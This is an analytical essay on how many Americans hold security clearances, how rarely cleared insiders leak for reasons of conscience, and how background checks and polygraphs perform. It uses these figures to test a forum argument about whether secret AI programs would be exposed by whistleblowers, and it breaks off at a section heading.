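# Insider leaks in large cleared workforces, and what their rarity implies for secret AI programs

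## How many people can see US secrets, and what counts as an ethics-driven leak?

A security clearance is an official finding that a person is trustworthy enough to see classified information up to a given level. Several million Americans hold one at any time, including soldiers, civil servants and employees of private contractors. Occasionally one of them gives secrets to the press because they believe the government is doing something wrong, as Edward Snowden did in 2013 with documents from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Such leaks draw enormous attention, but they are few relative to the number of people in a position to leak.

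That year a commenter on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and the dangers of advanced AI, turned this observation into an argument about AI projects that governments or companies keep secret. The comment answered *Snowdenizing UFAI*, a post proposing that fear of whistleblowers could hold back such projects ("UFAI" is unfriendly AI, a system built without making safety toward humans a goal). The commenter wrote that about 5 million people had a high security clearance, and 500,000 of them were outside contractors, as Snowden had been. Yet two decades had produced perhaps 10 or 20 ethics-driven leaks, none on the scale of Snowden's. Those leaks came before the crackdown then under way, so the commenter expected the rate to fall. The commenter concluded that people who leak data must be extremely rare and that project leaders "should not worry unduly".

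This argument uses a base rate, the frequency of an event in a whole population before anyone looks at the particular case. Both of its inputs were rough. The commenter said the 5 million was the top Google result, and gave the leak count with question marks. According to official figures, 5 million is about right, though it describes a slightly different group of people from the one the commenter had in mind.

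### What a clearance lets a person see

Clearances come in three levels, which the Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023) sets out by the harm that disclosure could do. Confidential information could cause "damage" to national security, Secret information "serious damage", and Top Secret information "exceptionally grave damage". (The Energy Department has its own names, L and Q, for what the official counts treat as Secret and Top Secret.)

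A clearance alone does not give someone access to classified information. The holder must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a "need to know", meaning that their job requires the particular information. Some information is further restricted to compartments, which are named bodies of classified information open only to people an agency has admitted individually, whatever their clearance. Sensitive Compartmented Information covers intelligence sources and methods. Special Access Programs cover highly sensitive policies and projects, and a secret AI program inside the government would presumably be one of these. So a Top Secret clearance does not let an analyst in one agency browse another agency's projects, and far fewer people could expose any given secret than hold the right level of clearance. The yearly counts do not show how many fewer, because they sort people by clearance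 level and type of employer, not by compartment.

A cleared person is eligible for access to classified information but is "in access" only while holding a post that uses it. Much of the gap between the two groups is military. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) oversees the clearance process, and its *2013 Report on Security Clearance Determinations* explains that the armed services clear people who might suddenly need classified information, many of whom see none until the need arises.

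These numbers exclude the president, the vice president, members of Congress and Supreme Court justices, who need no clearance to see secrets.

### The official counts

Nobody had fully counted the people with security clearances before 2010, according to *Number of Security Cleared Personnel Grew in 2012* by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research group. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had estimated 3.2 million for 1993 and 2.4 million in 2009. The 2009 estimate left out some intelligence employees, but even allowing for them, it was too low by nearly half. Congress then ordered a yearly report. The director of national intelligence soon asked to drop it, and it was kept only because public interest groups objected. Only estimates therefore exist for part of the commenter's two decades.

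From 2012 on, the ODNI report of 2013 and ODNI's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020) allow a direct comparison across the whole federal government:

| On October 1 | Eligible, all levels | In access, all levels | Eligible at Top Secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 4,917,751 | 3,119,041 | 1,409,969 |
| 2013 | 5,150,379 | 3,091,977 | 1,529,788 |
| 2018 | 4,074,815 | 2,872,234 | 1,327,889 |
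| 2019 | 4,243,937 | 2,949,756 | 1,384,060 |

The commenter's 5 million matches the eligible column, but that figure covers all three clearance levels, and most of those people held only a Confidential or Secret clearance. The right number for 2012 is 1.4 million if "high" clearance means Top Secret, or 3.1 million if the aim is to count people actually handling secrets.

The commenter's figure of 500,000 contractors is too low. ODNI counted 483,263 contractors with Top Secret eligibility in October 2012 and another 582,524 at the lower levels, about 1.07 million in all (and probably somewhat more, since some records did not show whether the person worked for the government or for a contractor). The commenter's figure matches only the Top Secret group. Contractors were more than a fifth of the cleared population, rather than the tenth implied by 500,000 out of 5 million, and about a third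 of everyone eligible at Top Secret.

The distinction between eligibility and access also matters much more for lower clearances than for Top Secret. In 2019, about 90 percent of the people eligible at Top Secret were in access, as were 95 percent of Top Secret contractors. Among government employees and service members with lower clearances, only half were. Either count is therefore a reasonable estimate for Top Secret programs, but the count of eligible people at all levels includes more than a million who had no access at the time. Some of those people had access earlier, and people who leave cleared posts remember what they learned, so the number in access undercounts the people who know secrets.

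Some of the change between years came from agencies cutting clearances and some from better record-keeping. *Security-Cleared Population Declined by 12% Last Year* (Aftergood, 2015) describes a drop of more than 635,000 in fiscal 2014, after agencies reviewed who still needed access. Most of the people removed had no access to classified information. FAS's *Security-Cleared Population Continues to Shrink* attributes a further 5.9 percent fall in 2015, to 4,249,053, mainly to the Defense Department's work on the quality of its data. If data corrections account for most of that fall of more than 250,000, the earlier totals were presumably too high by at least 100,000.

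For later years, the most detailed figures cover the Defense Department (now also called the Department of War) and its contractors. They appear in a chart in the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* from the Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body in charge of vetting reform. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, reads the chart as showing a rise from roughly 4.6 million eligible people in fiscal 2021 to roughly 5.5 million by early fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025. The number in access stayed between 2.2 and 2.4 million, so nearly all the growth was among people who are eligible but not in access, a group that has passed 3 million.

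So one department's eligible population now exceeds the 2013 peak for the whole government, but that does not mean more people are reading secrets. The Performance Accountability Council says the series includes people who have left their posts but remain eligible, and it attributes the recent growth to a hiring surge in the uniformed military and federal law enforcement. The series also omits four intelligence agencies that belong to the department: the NSA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Reconnaissance Office and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Some of the most closely held material sits in these agencies, and Snowden took his files from one of them, the NSA. The growth also came despite an effort in Congress to shrink cleared populations. Government Executive (2023) reported that the defense authorization act for fiscal 2024 included legislation for agencies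 to justify the size of theirs.

All these totals are rough. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) examined 305 statistics on the clearance process at seven agencies, all from one quarter of fiscal 2024, and found 191 of them (63 percent) inaccurate or incomplete. Head counts were less reliable than the other statistics. Of the 28 statistics on the size of the cleared population, 14 were inaccurate, nine of them by 50 percent or more, and another 10 were incomplete. Agencies report the number of cleared people in two places on ODNI's form, and at five of the seven agencies the two figures did not match.

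GAO gave each statistic equal weight, so its findings do not show that the national total is off by half. A missing figure from the National Capital Planning Commission, a small agency that had supplied none of the figures the auditors looked for, counted as much as one from the Defense Department, which accounts for about 93 percent of the people concerned. The audit also did not cover the yearly totals for 2012 to 2019, which ODNI compiled from three central databases after checking for duplicates. GAO's figure of about 5.4 million people in October 2022 includes those eligible only for a "sensitive position", who may never see classified information, so it cannot be used to extend the earlier series without adjustment.

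None of this defeats the 2013 argument. Even if the population count is off by a factor of two, 10 or 20 leaks is tiny by comparison. Which people are counted matters more than how accurately they are counted. Counting only the 1.2 million people who had Top Secret access in 2012, instead of everyone eligible for access that year, cuts the population to a quarter.

### Which disclosures count

The figure of 10 or 20 depends on how leaks are defined and classified. Here, a leak is an unauthorized disclosure of secret information to the press or the public, from any motive. An ethics-driven leak is one made mainly to expose something the leaker believes is wrong, whether or not that belief is correct. People who think the NSA's programs were lawful and useful can therefore still agree that Snowden's leak was ethics-driven. The commenter defined the motive more narrowly, distinguishing Snowden's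 specific moral objection from the general dislike of authority common among hackers.

Espionage differs from a leak in who receives the secret. A spy passes it to a foreign power. A few members of the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the atomic bomb, passed secrets to the Soviet Union. Spies can also act from conscience. Theodore Hall, a young physicist at Los Alamos, later explained that he had feared an American monopoly on the bomb. His case still counts as espionage because he told the Soviet Union rather than the public.

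People who mishandle secrets through carelessness do not intend to disclose them. In January 2023 a lawyer for Mike Pence, the former vice president, found papers with classified markings at Pence's home in Indiana. ISOO, the federal office that oversees the classification system, has issued guidance on how people who find such papers can identify and return them.

Leaks made to impress people can expose as much as leaks made in protest. Jack Teixeira, an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, shared classified documents about the war in Ukraine with friends in an online chat group, apparently in large part to impress them. The documents spread beyond the group, and the FBI arrested him in April 2023.

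Senior officials also disclose secrets to win policy arguments or damage rivals. In the summer of 2003, Lewis Libby, the vice president's chief of staff, gave a reporter details from a classified intelligence estimate on Iraq to defend the case for the war. Libby later testified that the president had approved this, which shows how hard it can be to say whether a senior official's disclosure is "unauthorized".

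Whistleblowing means reporting suspected wrongdoing to someone able to act on it, through lawful channels or outside them. It therefore overlaps with ethics-driven leaking, and the commenter treated the two as the same. Lawful whistleblowing is not a leak, because the information stays with people entitled to receive it. An intelligence officer used a lawful channel in August 2019 by filing a complaint with the intelligence community's inspector general about President Trump's phone call with the president of Ukraine.

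The 2013 argument uses evidence about ethics-driven leaks to draw a conclusion about everyone who leaks data. Another participant in the *Snowdenizing UFAI* thread imagined the NSA trying to work out how many earlier Snowdens had taken their secrets to the enemy instead of the public. Successful spying goes undetected, so it can't be counted the way leaks to newspapers can. A short list of public leaks is therefore little reassurance to the head of a secret AI program who fears losing its results to a rival state. The leaker's motive also hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether the public would find out. An airman showing off to friends can expose a program as thoroughly as a dissenter can, so a list limited to ethics-driven leaks undercounts the ways a secret gets out.

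## How often do cleared people leak for reasons of conscience?

The 2013 commenter guessed that two decades had produced 10 or 20 ethics-driven leaks, but did not list them. Checking the guess means deciding which leaks qualify, because the existing lists were made for other purposes. *Federal Cases Involving Unauthorized Disclosures to the News Media* (Rottman, Noble and colleagues, 2019) lists 65 cases from 1778 onward for the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which gives journalists legal help. The cases include leaks of unclassified information, leaks from grand juries and government spying on reporters. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), a study for the Defense Department, looks mainly at spies but also describes seven convicted leakers and their motives.

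### The known cases

This list includes people who held a US clearance, obtained classified information through it, and gave that information to the press or someone else outside the government in 1993 or later. Their names must be public through an admission, a conviction or a criminal charge, and their main reason must have been to expose something they thought wrong. Each person counts once, however much they disclosed. Cases that arguably fail one of these conditions stay on the list, marked as disputed.

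| Year | Who | What they disclosed | Stated motive | Disputed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Jeffrey Sterling, formerly CIA | A CIA operation against Iran's nuclear program | None; he denies being the source | Yes: source and motive |
| 2004 | Thomas Tamm, Justice Department | The existence of NSA wiretapping without warrants | Believed it was illegal | No |
| 2005 | Matthew Diaz, Navy | Names of 551 detainees at Guantanamo Bay | Thought the government was unlawfully keeping lawyers from them | Yes: recipient |
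| 2005 | Russell Tice, NSA | Information about NSA surveillance | Believed it was illegal | Yes: what he disclosed |
| 2006 | Thomas Drake, NSA | Material about an NSA program | Thought the program wasteful and ineffective | Yes: whether it was classified |
| 2007 | John Kiriakou, formerly CIA | The waterboarding of a prisoner; later, a covert officer's name | Opposition to torture | Yes: motive |
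| 2009 | Shamai Leibowitz, FBI contractor | Transcripts of FBI wiretaps on the Israeli embassy | Feared an Israeli attack on Iran | No |
| 2010 | Chelsea Manning, Army | War reports, diplomatic cables, detainee files | Wanted the public to see how the US fought its wars | No |
| 2013 | Edward Snowden, NSA contractor | NSA surveillance programs | Thought mass surveillance wrong | No |
| 2014 | Daniel Hale, intelligence contractor | Documents on drone strikes | Thought the killings wrong | No |
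| 2016 | Terry Albury, FBI | Internal rules on informants and surveillance | Thought the FBI targeted minorities unfairly | No |
| 2017 | Reality Winner, NSA contractor | A report on Russian attacks on US election systems | Thought officials were misleading the public | No |
| 2025 | Aurelio Perez-Lugones, contractor | Classified material behind five newspaper articles (alleged) | Anger at "recent government activity" | Yes: unproven charge, vague motive |
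| 2026 | Ian Brinksman, CIA contractor | CIA reports on Israel and the war on Iran (alleged) | None known | Yes: unproven charge, mixed motive |

That makes 14 people, seven of them undisputed cases. Eight of the 14 acted before Snowden, including three of the undisputed cases. The commenter's two decades therefore had between three and eight known cases, a little below the guess.

Each disputed case is doubtful for a different reason. Diaz, a Navy lawyer, acted because he thought the government was defying a Supreme Court ruling on detainees' rights. But he mailed the names to a lawyer at a civil rights group, who turned them over to a court, and Herbig doubts that he meant them for publication. Prosecutors charged Drake under the Espionage Act, the 1917 law against disclosing defense information, but dropped those charges when he admitted to misusing an NSA computer. He maintains that he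 gave the reporter nothing classified. Sterling had taken his worries about the Iran operation to Senate staff, which fits a motive of conscience, but prosecutors blamed a grudge over his failed discrimination suit against the CIA.

Kiriakou's account of himself changed over time. In a December 2007 television interview, he confirmed that the CIA had waterboarded Abu Zubaydah, a terrorism suspect. He defended the technique as productive, but also called it torture and said the agency should probably stop using it. Herbig describes him as a talkative man who enjoyed reporters' attention and became a firm opponent of torture only after protesters took up his case. He was convicted for emailing a reporter the name of a covert officer, not for confirming the waterboarding.

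The two newest cases rest on accusations. *Justice Department charges ex-government contractor with leaking to Washington Post reporter* (Cole, Polantz and Voytek, 2026) reports that a prosecutor told a court Perez-Lugones was angry about recent government activity. That is weak evidence that he had a moral objection to anything in particular. *DOJ Accuses CIA Contractor Of Leaking To Anti-Imperialist Substack* (Gosztola, 2026) reports that Brinksman allegedly opened at least five reports in a classified CIA database and passed on details to the journalist Aída Chávez, who wrote about them in her newsletter. Chávez wrote that the public deserved to know about the assessments. Brinksman may have agreed, but investigators believe the two were romantically involved, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *CIA contractor charged with leaking classified reports to journalist* (2026). He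 had told a friend that he found it fulfilling to help launch a journalist's publication.

Officials have questioned Snowden's motives too. The House Intelligence Committee's *Executive Summary of Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016) notes that he began his mass downloads two weeks after a reprimand over a workplace quarrel, and eight months before the congressional testimony that he later called his breaking point. This is a fair objection to part of his story, but a quarrel about computer updates does not explain why he took evidence of surveillance to reporters and asked them to leave operational matters alone. Ewen MacAskill, one of the *Guardian* reporters who met him in Hong Kong, described that request to Computer Weekly in *Why only 1% of the Snowden Archive will ever be published*. Herbig sees in Manning a young person's ego, idealism and poor judgment, but no specific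 misconduct that Manning meant to expose. Idealism is still a motive of conscience, however unfocused, so both cases count as undisputed.

The count of 14 leaves out several well-known leakers because they fail the test of motive. Stephen Kim, a State Department contractor who told a Fox News reporter about North Korea's nuclear plans, signed a statement that he was not a whistleblower, and had told the FBI that the reporter "exploited my vanity". Donald Sachtleben, a retired FBI bomb technician working as a contractor, told a reporter about a foiled bomb plot and seems to have liked being the expert. Lawrence Franklin, a Pentagon analyst, gave information about Iran to two pro-Israel lobbyists. Joshua Schulte sent CIA hacking tools to WikiLeaks, a website that publishes secret documents. Prosecutors described the leak as revenge on his colleagues, and he denied being the source. Prosecutors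 charged former FBI director James Comey in October 2026 over a ten-year-old disclosure to *The New York Times*, and he also maintains his innocence, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Former FBI director charged with leaking defense information* (2026). A looser rule would add a few of these people, but it would not raise the count from 14 to 100.

### The rate per person-year

A person-year is one person holding access for one year. Five million people over 20 years make 100 million person-years, so the commenter's figure of 10 to 20 leaks works out to 1 to 2 per 10 million person-years. Counting only the roughly 1.3 million people with Top Secret clearance reduces the total to 26 million person-years, and the same number of leaks then gives a rate of about 4 to 8 per 10 million.

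Using the list above instead of the guess gives lower rates. The last column covers 34 years, from 1993 to 2026.

| Leaks per 10 million person-years | Guess: 10–20 leaks in 20 years | Known cases before Snowden: 3–8 in 20 years | All known cases: 7–14 in 34 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone eligible (5 million) | 1–2 | 0.3–0.8 | 0.4–0.8 |
| People in access (3.1 million) | 1.6–3.2 | 0.5–1.3 | 0.7–1.3 |
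| Top Secret (1.3 million) | 3.8–7.7 | 1.2–3.1 | 1.6–3.2 |

The Top Secret row is the most useful because most people on the list held that clearance. At 1.6 to 3.2 per 10 million per year, a person who holds a Top Secret clearance for a 20-year career has a 1 in 320,000 to 1 in 160,000 chance of becoming a publicly known ethics-driven leaker. The whole Top Secret workforce produces one such leaker every two and a half to five years.

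These figures assume the cleared population stayed at its recent size. If the old estimate of 3.2 million cleared people in 1993 was right, the number of person-years is smaller and the rates for everyone eligible are somewhat higher, though by no more than about half. Chance matters more because leaks are so few. If leaks happen independently, a count of seven is compatible with a long-run average of anywhere from about three to 14 over the same period. The table includes decimal places to show the arithmetic, but the figures support only an order of magnitude, which is a few leaks per 10 million person-years at most.

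The rate is also an average over everyone with a clearance, including people who work on maintenance schedules or satellite parts and never see anything they would call wrong. The rate among people who have seen something that troubled them must be higher, perhaps much higher, but nobody knows how many of them kept quiet.

### Was Snowden's leak the first on its scale?

The commenter also claimed that no ethics-driven leak in the previous two decades matched Snowden's in scale. The obvious test is the leak by Manning, who was a 22-year-old Army intelligence analyst in Iraq when she copied what an indictment calls "four nearly complete databases". According to the Justice Department's *WikiLeaks Founder Julian Assange Charged in 18-Count Superseding Indictment*, which quotes the indictment, they held about 90,000 reports from the war in Afghanistan, 400,000 from Iraq, 250,000 State Department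 cables and 800 assessments of Guantanamo detainees. That is about 740,000 documents.

Most of the documents became public. WikiLeaks posted 391,832 Iraq documents and about 77,000 Afghan ones, according to EBSCO's *WikiLeaks Iraq War Documents*. It released the cables in stages and at first let newspapers screen them for names that could put people in danger. Then a password leaked, and Herbig writes that Julian Assange, who ran the site, quickly released most of the remaining material unfiltered.

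Snowden took far more documents than have been published. The House Intelligence Committee says he removed more than 1.5 million from NSA networks. Journalists received fewer, though they disagree about how many. Alan Rusbridger, then editor of *The Guardian*, told a British parliamentary inquiry that his paper had about 58,000 and had published 26, according to Mic's *99% Of Edward Snowden's Secret Files Still Haven't Been Published*. Glenn Greenwald, who had a fuller set, spoke of hundreds of thousands. Cryptome (2013), a website that collects leaked documents, kept a running tally of published pages, which had reached 7,361 by November 2016. Even if each page were a separate document, Manning's published documents would outnumber Snowden's by about a hundred to one.

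MacAskill gave Computer Weekly several reasons why so little came out. Most of the NSA files were technical and full of codewords, unlike the State Department cables, which diplomats had written in plain prose. Some files concerned operations that Snowden had asked reporters not to cover, and he did not want the files published in bulk. MacAskill said the main reason was that readers were losing interest. Even so, about ten years after the first stories, Computer Weekly found three new revelations from the archive in a doctoral thesis, including that the NSA had broken into Russia's system for intercepting communications.

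Snowden's files were much more sensitive than Manning's, which were mostly Secret or below. Only 15,652 of the cables, about 6 percent, were Secret, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *WikiLeaks 101*. Snowden exposed Top Secret programs, including the bulk collection of Americans' phone records and PRISM, which gathered data from internet companies. The House Intelligence Committee found that most of what he took had nothing to do with privacy and concerned military, defense and intelligence programs. It called his leak the most damaging public release in the history of US intelligence. But the committee did not interview Snowden or his co-workers directly, and outsiders cannot check its judgment because it kept most of its 36-page review classified. Manning's disclosures also increased the danger to Afghans and Iraqis who cooperated with the United States, according to one official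 assessment in BuzzFeed News' *Here Are The Never-Before-Seen US Government Damage Reports*.

Manning's leak was broader, covering two wars, a prison and American diplomacy around the world. Snowden's published files went deeper into one subject, surveillance by the NSA and its British partner, GCHQ.

The commenter was right about sensitivity and the number of documents taken, but wrong about the number published. Herbig writes that the scale of Manning's theft dwarfed all earlier leaks, and it happened three years before the comment. Size may be the wrong thing to measure, though, if the question is whether a program stays secret. Tamm revealed the existence of a secret surveillance program by telling a reporter about it, without a database or a memory stick.

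### The leakers nobody identified

The list leaves out everyone whose name never became public. In December 2005 *The New York Times* reported that the NSA was wiretapping people in the United States without warrants. It wrote that nearly a dozen current and former officials had talked to its reporters because they were worried about the program's legality and oversight. Those people fit the definition of an ethics-driven leaker almost exactly. Two, Tamm and Tice, later came forward. Adding the other nine or so would more than double the eight known cases from before Snowden, and they all come from one newspaper article. (They exposed one program between them, so the number of secrets exposed would grow by much less than the number of leakers.)

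Investigators rarely identify leakers. Between 2005 and 2009, agencies referred 153 suspected leaks to the Justice Department, which identified 14 suspects and indicted none, according to Herbig. The list is therefore partly a record of whom the government chose to pursue, which may explain why it has nobody from 1993 to 2002. Rottman and colleagues have only two entries for 1993 to 2000, an inquiry into leaks from a special prosecutor's office and the case of Wen Ho Lee, a nuclear scientist who sued over leaks about himself. The closest case to a leak for reasons of conscience in those years was that of Richard Nuccio, a State Department official. In 1995 he told a congressman about a CIA informant's links to killings in Guatemala, and the congressman told the press. It is arguable whether Nuccio leaked at all, since he went to a member of Congress.

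Senior officials are a much larger gap. For *Impact*, a study of how the press affects federal policy, Linsky (1986) interviewed almost 500 White House officials and members of Congress who had served under presidents from Johnson to Reagan, according to Time. About 42 percent said they had given confidential information to reporters, and the share hardly changed from one administration to the next. When asked why, 78 percent said they wanted to counter false or misleading information.

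Forty-two percent of 500 is about 210 people. If each respondent had spent ten years in office, a generous assumption, that would be at least one leaker for every 24 person-years, compared with one for every three to six million person-years among the known cases.

The two figures can be so far apart because they measure different things. "Confidential information" in the survey could be a draft budget or gossip about a nomination, and members of Congress need no clearance. The survey also asked whether someone had ever leaked, so it can't give a yearly rate. Someone who leaks to correct a falsehood may be acting on conscience or trying to win a policy dispute, and the officials were describing their own motives. But even if only one in a thousand of these leaks involved a classified secret and a sincere moral objection, the rate among senior officials would be more than a hundred times the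 rate in the table. The commenter's evidence concerns the rank and file, so it would be a mistake to apply it to the people at the top of a secret program.

### How leakers compare with spies

The Defense Department has studied spies for longer than it has studied leakers. It set up a research center on espionage in 1986, after the discovery that John Walker, a Navy radioman, had spied for the Soviet Union for 20 years. Herbig's study, the center's fourth report, uses press accounts, books and other open sources to examine 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offenses between 1947 and 2015. Most were convicted, but the study also includes people who defected, died or received immunity before a trial if the evidence against them was clear.

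| Began spying | People | Main motive money | Main motive divided loyalties | Main motive disgruntlement | Share who gave, or tried to give, secrets to a foreign government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 68 | 44% | 22% | 17% | 94% |
| 1980–1989 | 74 | 63% | 18% | 7% | 95% |
| 1990–2015 | 67 | 37% | 35% | 15% | 78% |

Money peaked as a motive in the 1980s, when many young service members tried to sell secrets, often without success. Since then, divided loyalties, meaning putting another country or cause ahead of the United States, have become almost as common a motive. Herbig attributes this partly to easier travel and communication and to more people with foreign ties in sensitive jobs. The makeup of the study's latest group also explains part of the change, because it includes more leakers, unregistered foreign agents and people who broke export laws.

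Of the 67 people who began after 1989, about 52 passed secrets to a foreign government or tried to. Investigators stopped about a quarter of the 67 before they could pass anything on. The list of ethics-driven leakers for the same years has five undisputed names and five disputed ones, so known spies and would-be spies outnumber known leakers of conscience by between five and ten to one. Not all the spies had clearances, but even if they had, the rate would be only about 7 per 10 million person-years of access. Both kinds of betrayal are therefore rare. The true ratio of spies to leakers is probably higher, since these counts leave out undetected spies.

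The study cannot show how often spies acted from conscience, because its coders had no category for it. Their categories were money, divided loyalties, disgruntlement, ingratiation (a wish to please someone), coercion, thrills, and recognition or ego. An idealist like Leibowitz, who told his judge he believed he was acting in the best interests of the American people, had to go under one of those headings. Payment is not a reliable guide to motive either. Among people who began after 1989 and whose payments are known, 68 percent received nothing, but across the whole study half of the unpaid were caught before they could hand anything over.

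## How do agencies screen people before and after they are cleared?

Screening could make leaks of conscience rare by turning away the people who would commit them, though agencies mostly reject people over debt, crime, foreign ties or dishonesty. To see where agencies might catch a future leaker, suppose the NSA has offered an applicant an analyst's job that requires a Top Secret clearance.

### The form, the investigation and the decision

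Applicants first fill out Standard Form 86, a questionnaire of more than 100 pages that covers homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, travel, arrests, drug use, drinking, debts and mental health. Its questions about political associations concern terrorism and the violent overthrow of the government, so someone who only thinks the government keeps too many secrets has nothing to report there. A simpler form is slowly replacing it. The Performance Accountability Council reports that only about 300 people completed the new form between April and June 2026.

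Investigators then check the answers against police, court and credit records, and interview the applicant and people who know them. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) conducts 95 percent of the government's background investigations, according to *Personnel Vetting* (Czyz, 2026), GAO testimony to Congress. The NSA is one of a few agencies that can run their own. DCSA's investigations for the most sensitive posts, including those that need a Top Secret clearance, took 82 days on average in the same three months of 2026. The Performance Accountability Council estimates that about 80 percent of federal workers going through vetting can start their jobs earlier, on a preliminary decision, though only about half of agencies supplied data.

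Investigators get most of their information from a few sources. A study of polygraph programs for the Department of Defense (2011) cites earlier Pentagon research on people with Top Secret clearances who were due for reinvestigation. The questionnaire, the interview with the person and the credit check together identified 87 to 95 percent of the cases with a possible problem, so conversations with neighbors and colleagues, where someone's moral or political views might come up, added little. Applicants also leave things out. In another Pentagon study, about 38 percent of people with a reportable offense had not listed it.

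An adjudicator then weighs the whole file against 13 published guidelines, which cover allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behavior, personal conduct (largely honesty), finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, crime, handling of protected information, outside activities and misuse of computers. DCSA completed about 722,800 adjudications in fiscal 2025, according to its *Personnel Vetting* (2025).

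Only two of the guidelines are directly relevant to press leaks. The one on protected information lists disclosure to the media as a reason to refuse a clearance, but that identifies only people who have already leaked. The one on allegiance covers treason, sedition and support for overthrowing the government by force, but not lawful dissent. The guideline on finances is more useful against spies. Money was a common motive among the spies in Herbig's study, but none of the seven undisputed leakers of conscience acted for money.

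Political posts on social media are a poor way to predict who will leak. Investigators have been allowed to read an applicant's public posts since 2016, and Reality Winner had criticized President Trump online before her leak in 2017. But millions of other Americans had also criticized him online, and nearly all of them would never leak anything. Even if agencies could lawfully reject people for such opinions, they would lose a large part of their workforce to stop a handful of leaks.

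### What a polygraph can find

Our applicant must also take a polygraph test, which records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions. Most of the Pentagon's screening tests cover counterintelligence subjects such as spying and sabotage. The NSA adds questions about serious crime, drugs and lies on the questionnaire. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) lists unauthorized disclosure of classified information as one of six topics the Energy Department's test covered at the time. The polygraph is the step where an agency can ask someone directly about leaking, but the question concerns the past, so an applicant who has never held a secret can truthfully answer no.

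The National Research Council, part of the National Academies, wrote its study after the Energy Department asked for scientific advice on screening. Its best-known example imagines 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. The test has an accuracy index of 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, which the committee thought better than any real polygraph. An examiner can choose how suspicious a response must be to count as a failure. If the examiner sets that threshold to catch 8 of the 10 spies, the National Research Council calculated these results:

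| | Spies | Loyal employees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | 8 | 1,598 | 1,606 |
| Pass | 2 | 8,392 | 8,394 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

The test correctly classifies 80 percent of the spies and 84 percent of everyone else. Yet only 8 of the 1,606 people who fail are spies, or about 1 in 200, because loyal employees far outnumber spies.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer for any group. The chance that a person who fails is a spy equals the share of all examinees who are spies and fail, divided by the share of all examinees who fail:

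(0.8 × 0.001) ÷ (0.8 × 0.001 + 0.16 × 0.999) ≈ 0.005

A spy is five times as likely to fail as a loyal employee (80 percent against 16 percent), so failing multiplies the odds that someone is a spy by five. Because those odds start at 1 to 999, they are still only about 1 to 200 after a failure.

People who leak for ethical reasons are far rarer than the spies in this example. The estimates in the table below come from the known cases and cover a 20-year career with a Top Secret clearance. Suppose, generously, that a test could pick out future leakers as well as the imaginary polygraph picks out spies.

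| Whom the test is meant to find | Share of people tested | Innocent people who fail for each one caught |
|---|---|---|
| Spies in the 2003 example | 1 in 1,000 | 200 |
| Future leakers, if 99 stay unknown for each known one | 1 in 1,600 | 320 |
| Future leakers, higher estimate | 1 in 160,000 | 32,000 |
| Future leakers, lower estimate | 1 in 320,000 | 64,000 |

At the higher estimate, a Top Secret workforce of 1.3 million contains about eight future leakers. The test would catch six or seven of them and fail about 208,000 other people. For even half of those who fail to be future leakers, the share of innocent people who fail would have to drop from 16 percent to about 1 in 200,000. The assumption is generous because most future leakers have nothing to hide when they take the test. Thomas Tamm learned about the NSA's wiretapping through his job at the Justice Department, so he could not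 have been planning to expose it when he applied.

Failing a polygraph is much stronger evidence of guilt when investigators already have suspects. If half of the 10,000 people tested were guilty, between 83 and 98 percent of those who failed would be guilty, depending on the threshold. Inquiries into particular leaks, for which agencies used the polygraph in 2025 and 2026, are closer to this case, but an inquiry that tests hundreds of people has the same problem as routine screening.

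Agencies can avoid thousands of false accusations by failing fewer people. In the National Research Council's example, a more lenient threshold fails only 39 loyal employees, but 8 of the 10 spies pass. Real screening seems to be roughly this lenient. Of 8,784 counterintelligence tests that the Pentagon reported on in 2001, only 290, or 3 percent, produced a significant response or substantive information. The council thought that a test of this kind would probably have missed Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow, even if he had taken it three times over 15 years. Its members worried more that officials at several agencies seemed to believe that passing cleared a person of suspicion.

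### Deterrence and admissions

Agencies reply that the polygraph deters wrongdoing and gets people to confess, whether or not it can detect a lie. The evidence on confessions is fairly strong. The Department of Defense study counted 41,057 screening tests in the year to April 2011 and 3,903 admissions of misconduct, excluding those at the NSA, which had not yet begun tracking them automatically. During a later five-month period, NSA examiners recorded 1,555 admissions, in about a fifth of their tests. In a trial on 85 prospective employees of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, 36 percent of the tests produced new information. One person admitted giving stolen classified information to a foreign diplomat, and another admitted sabotaging an Army aircraft.

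The Pentagon had told the study's team not to debate the polygraph's value, and two of the team's three members had run a polygraph program or given the tests, so the study's praise for the programs is less reliable than its figures. An admission is useful even if the test that prompted it cannot detect lies. But the admissions were of limited use for stopping leaks, because only 85 of the NSA's 1,555 concerned counterintelligence. The rest were about matters such as drugs, theft and false forms.

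The polygraph's deterrent effect is harder to judge. The Pentagon's team found no reliable study of it. The National Research Council thought some deterrent effect was likely but was struck by how little scientific evidence there was. Any such effect depends on people believing that the test works and caring whether they are caught. The test probably would not have deterred Snowden, who named himself as the source within days of the first stories.

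An agency still has to decide what to do with people who fail a polygraph and admit nothing. In 2011 the NSA kept retesting applicants until they passed, admitted something disqualifying or lost their sponsor. The Defense Intelligence Agency refused to hire applicants who could not pass. Existing employees were treated better because Pentagon rules barred managers from punishing anyone for an unexplained failure alone. They usually kept their access while they waited for another test, often for months. The CIA had been harsher at one point, leaving officers effectively suspended, some for years, over several hundred unresolved cases. In 2006, three years after the National Research Council's criticism, the Energy Department stopped testing employees without a specific cause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

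### The secrecy agreement

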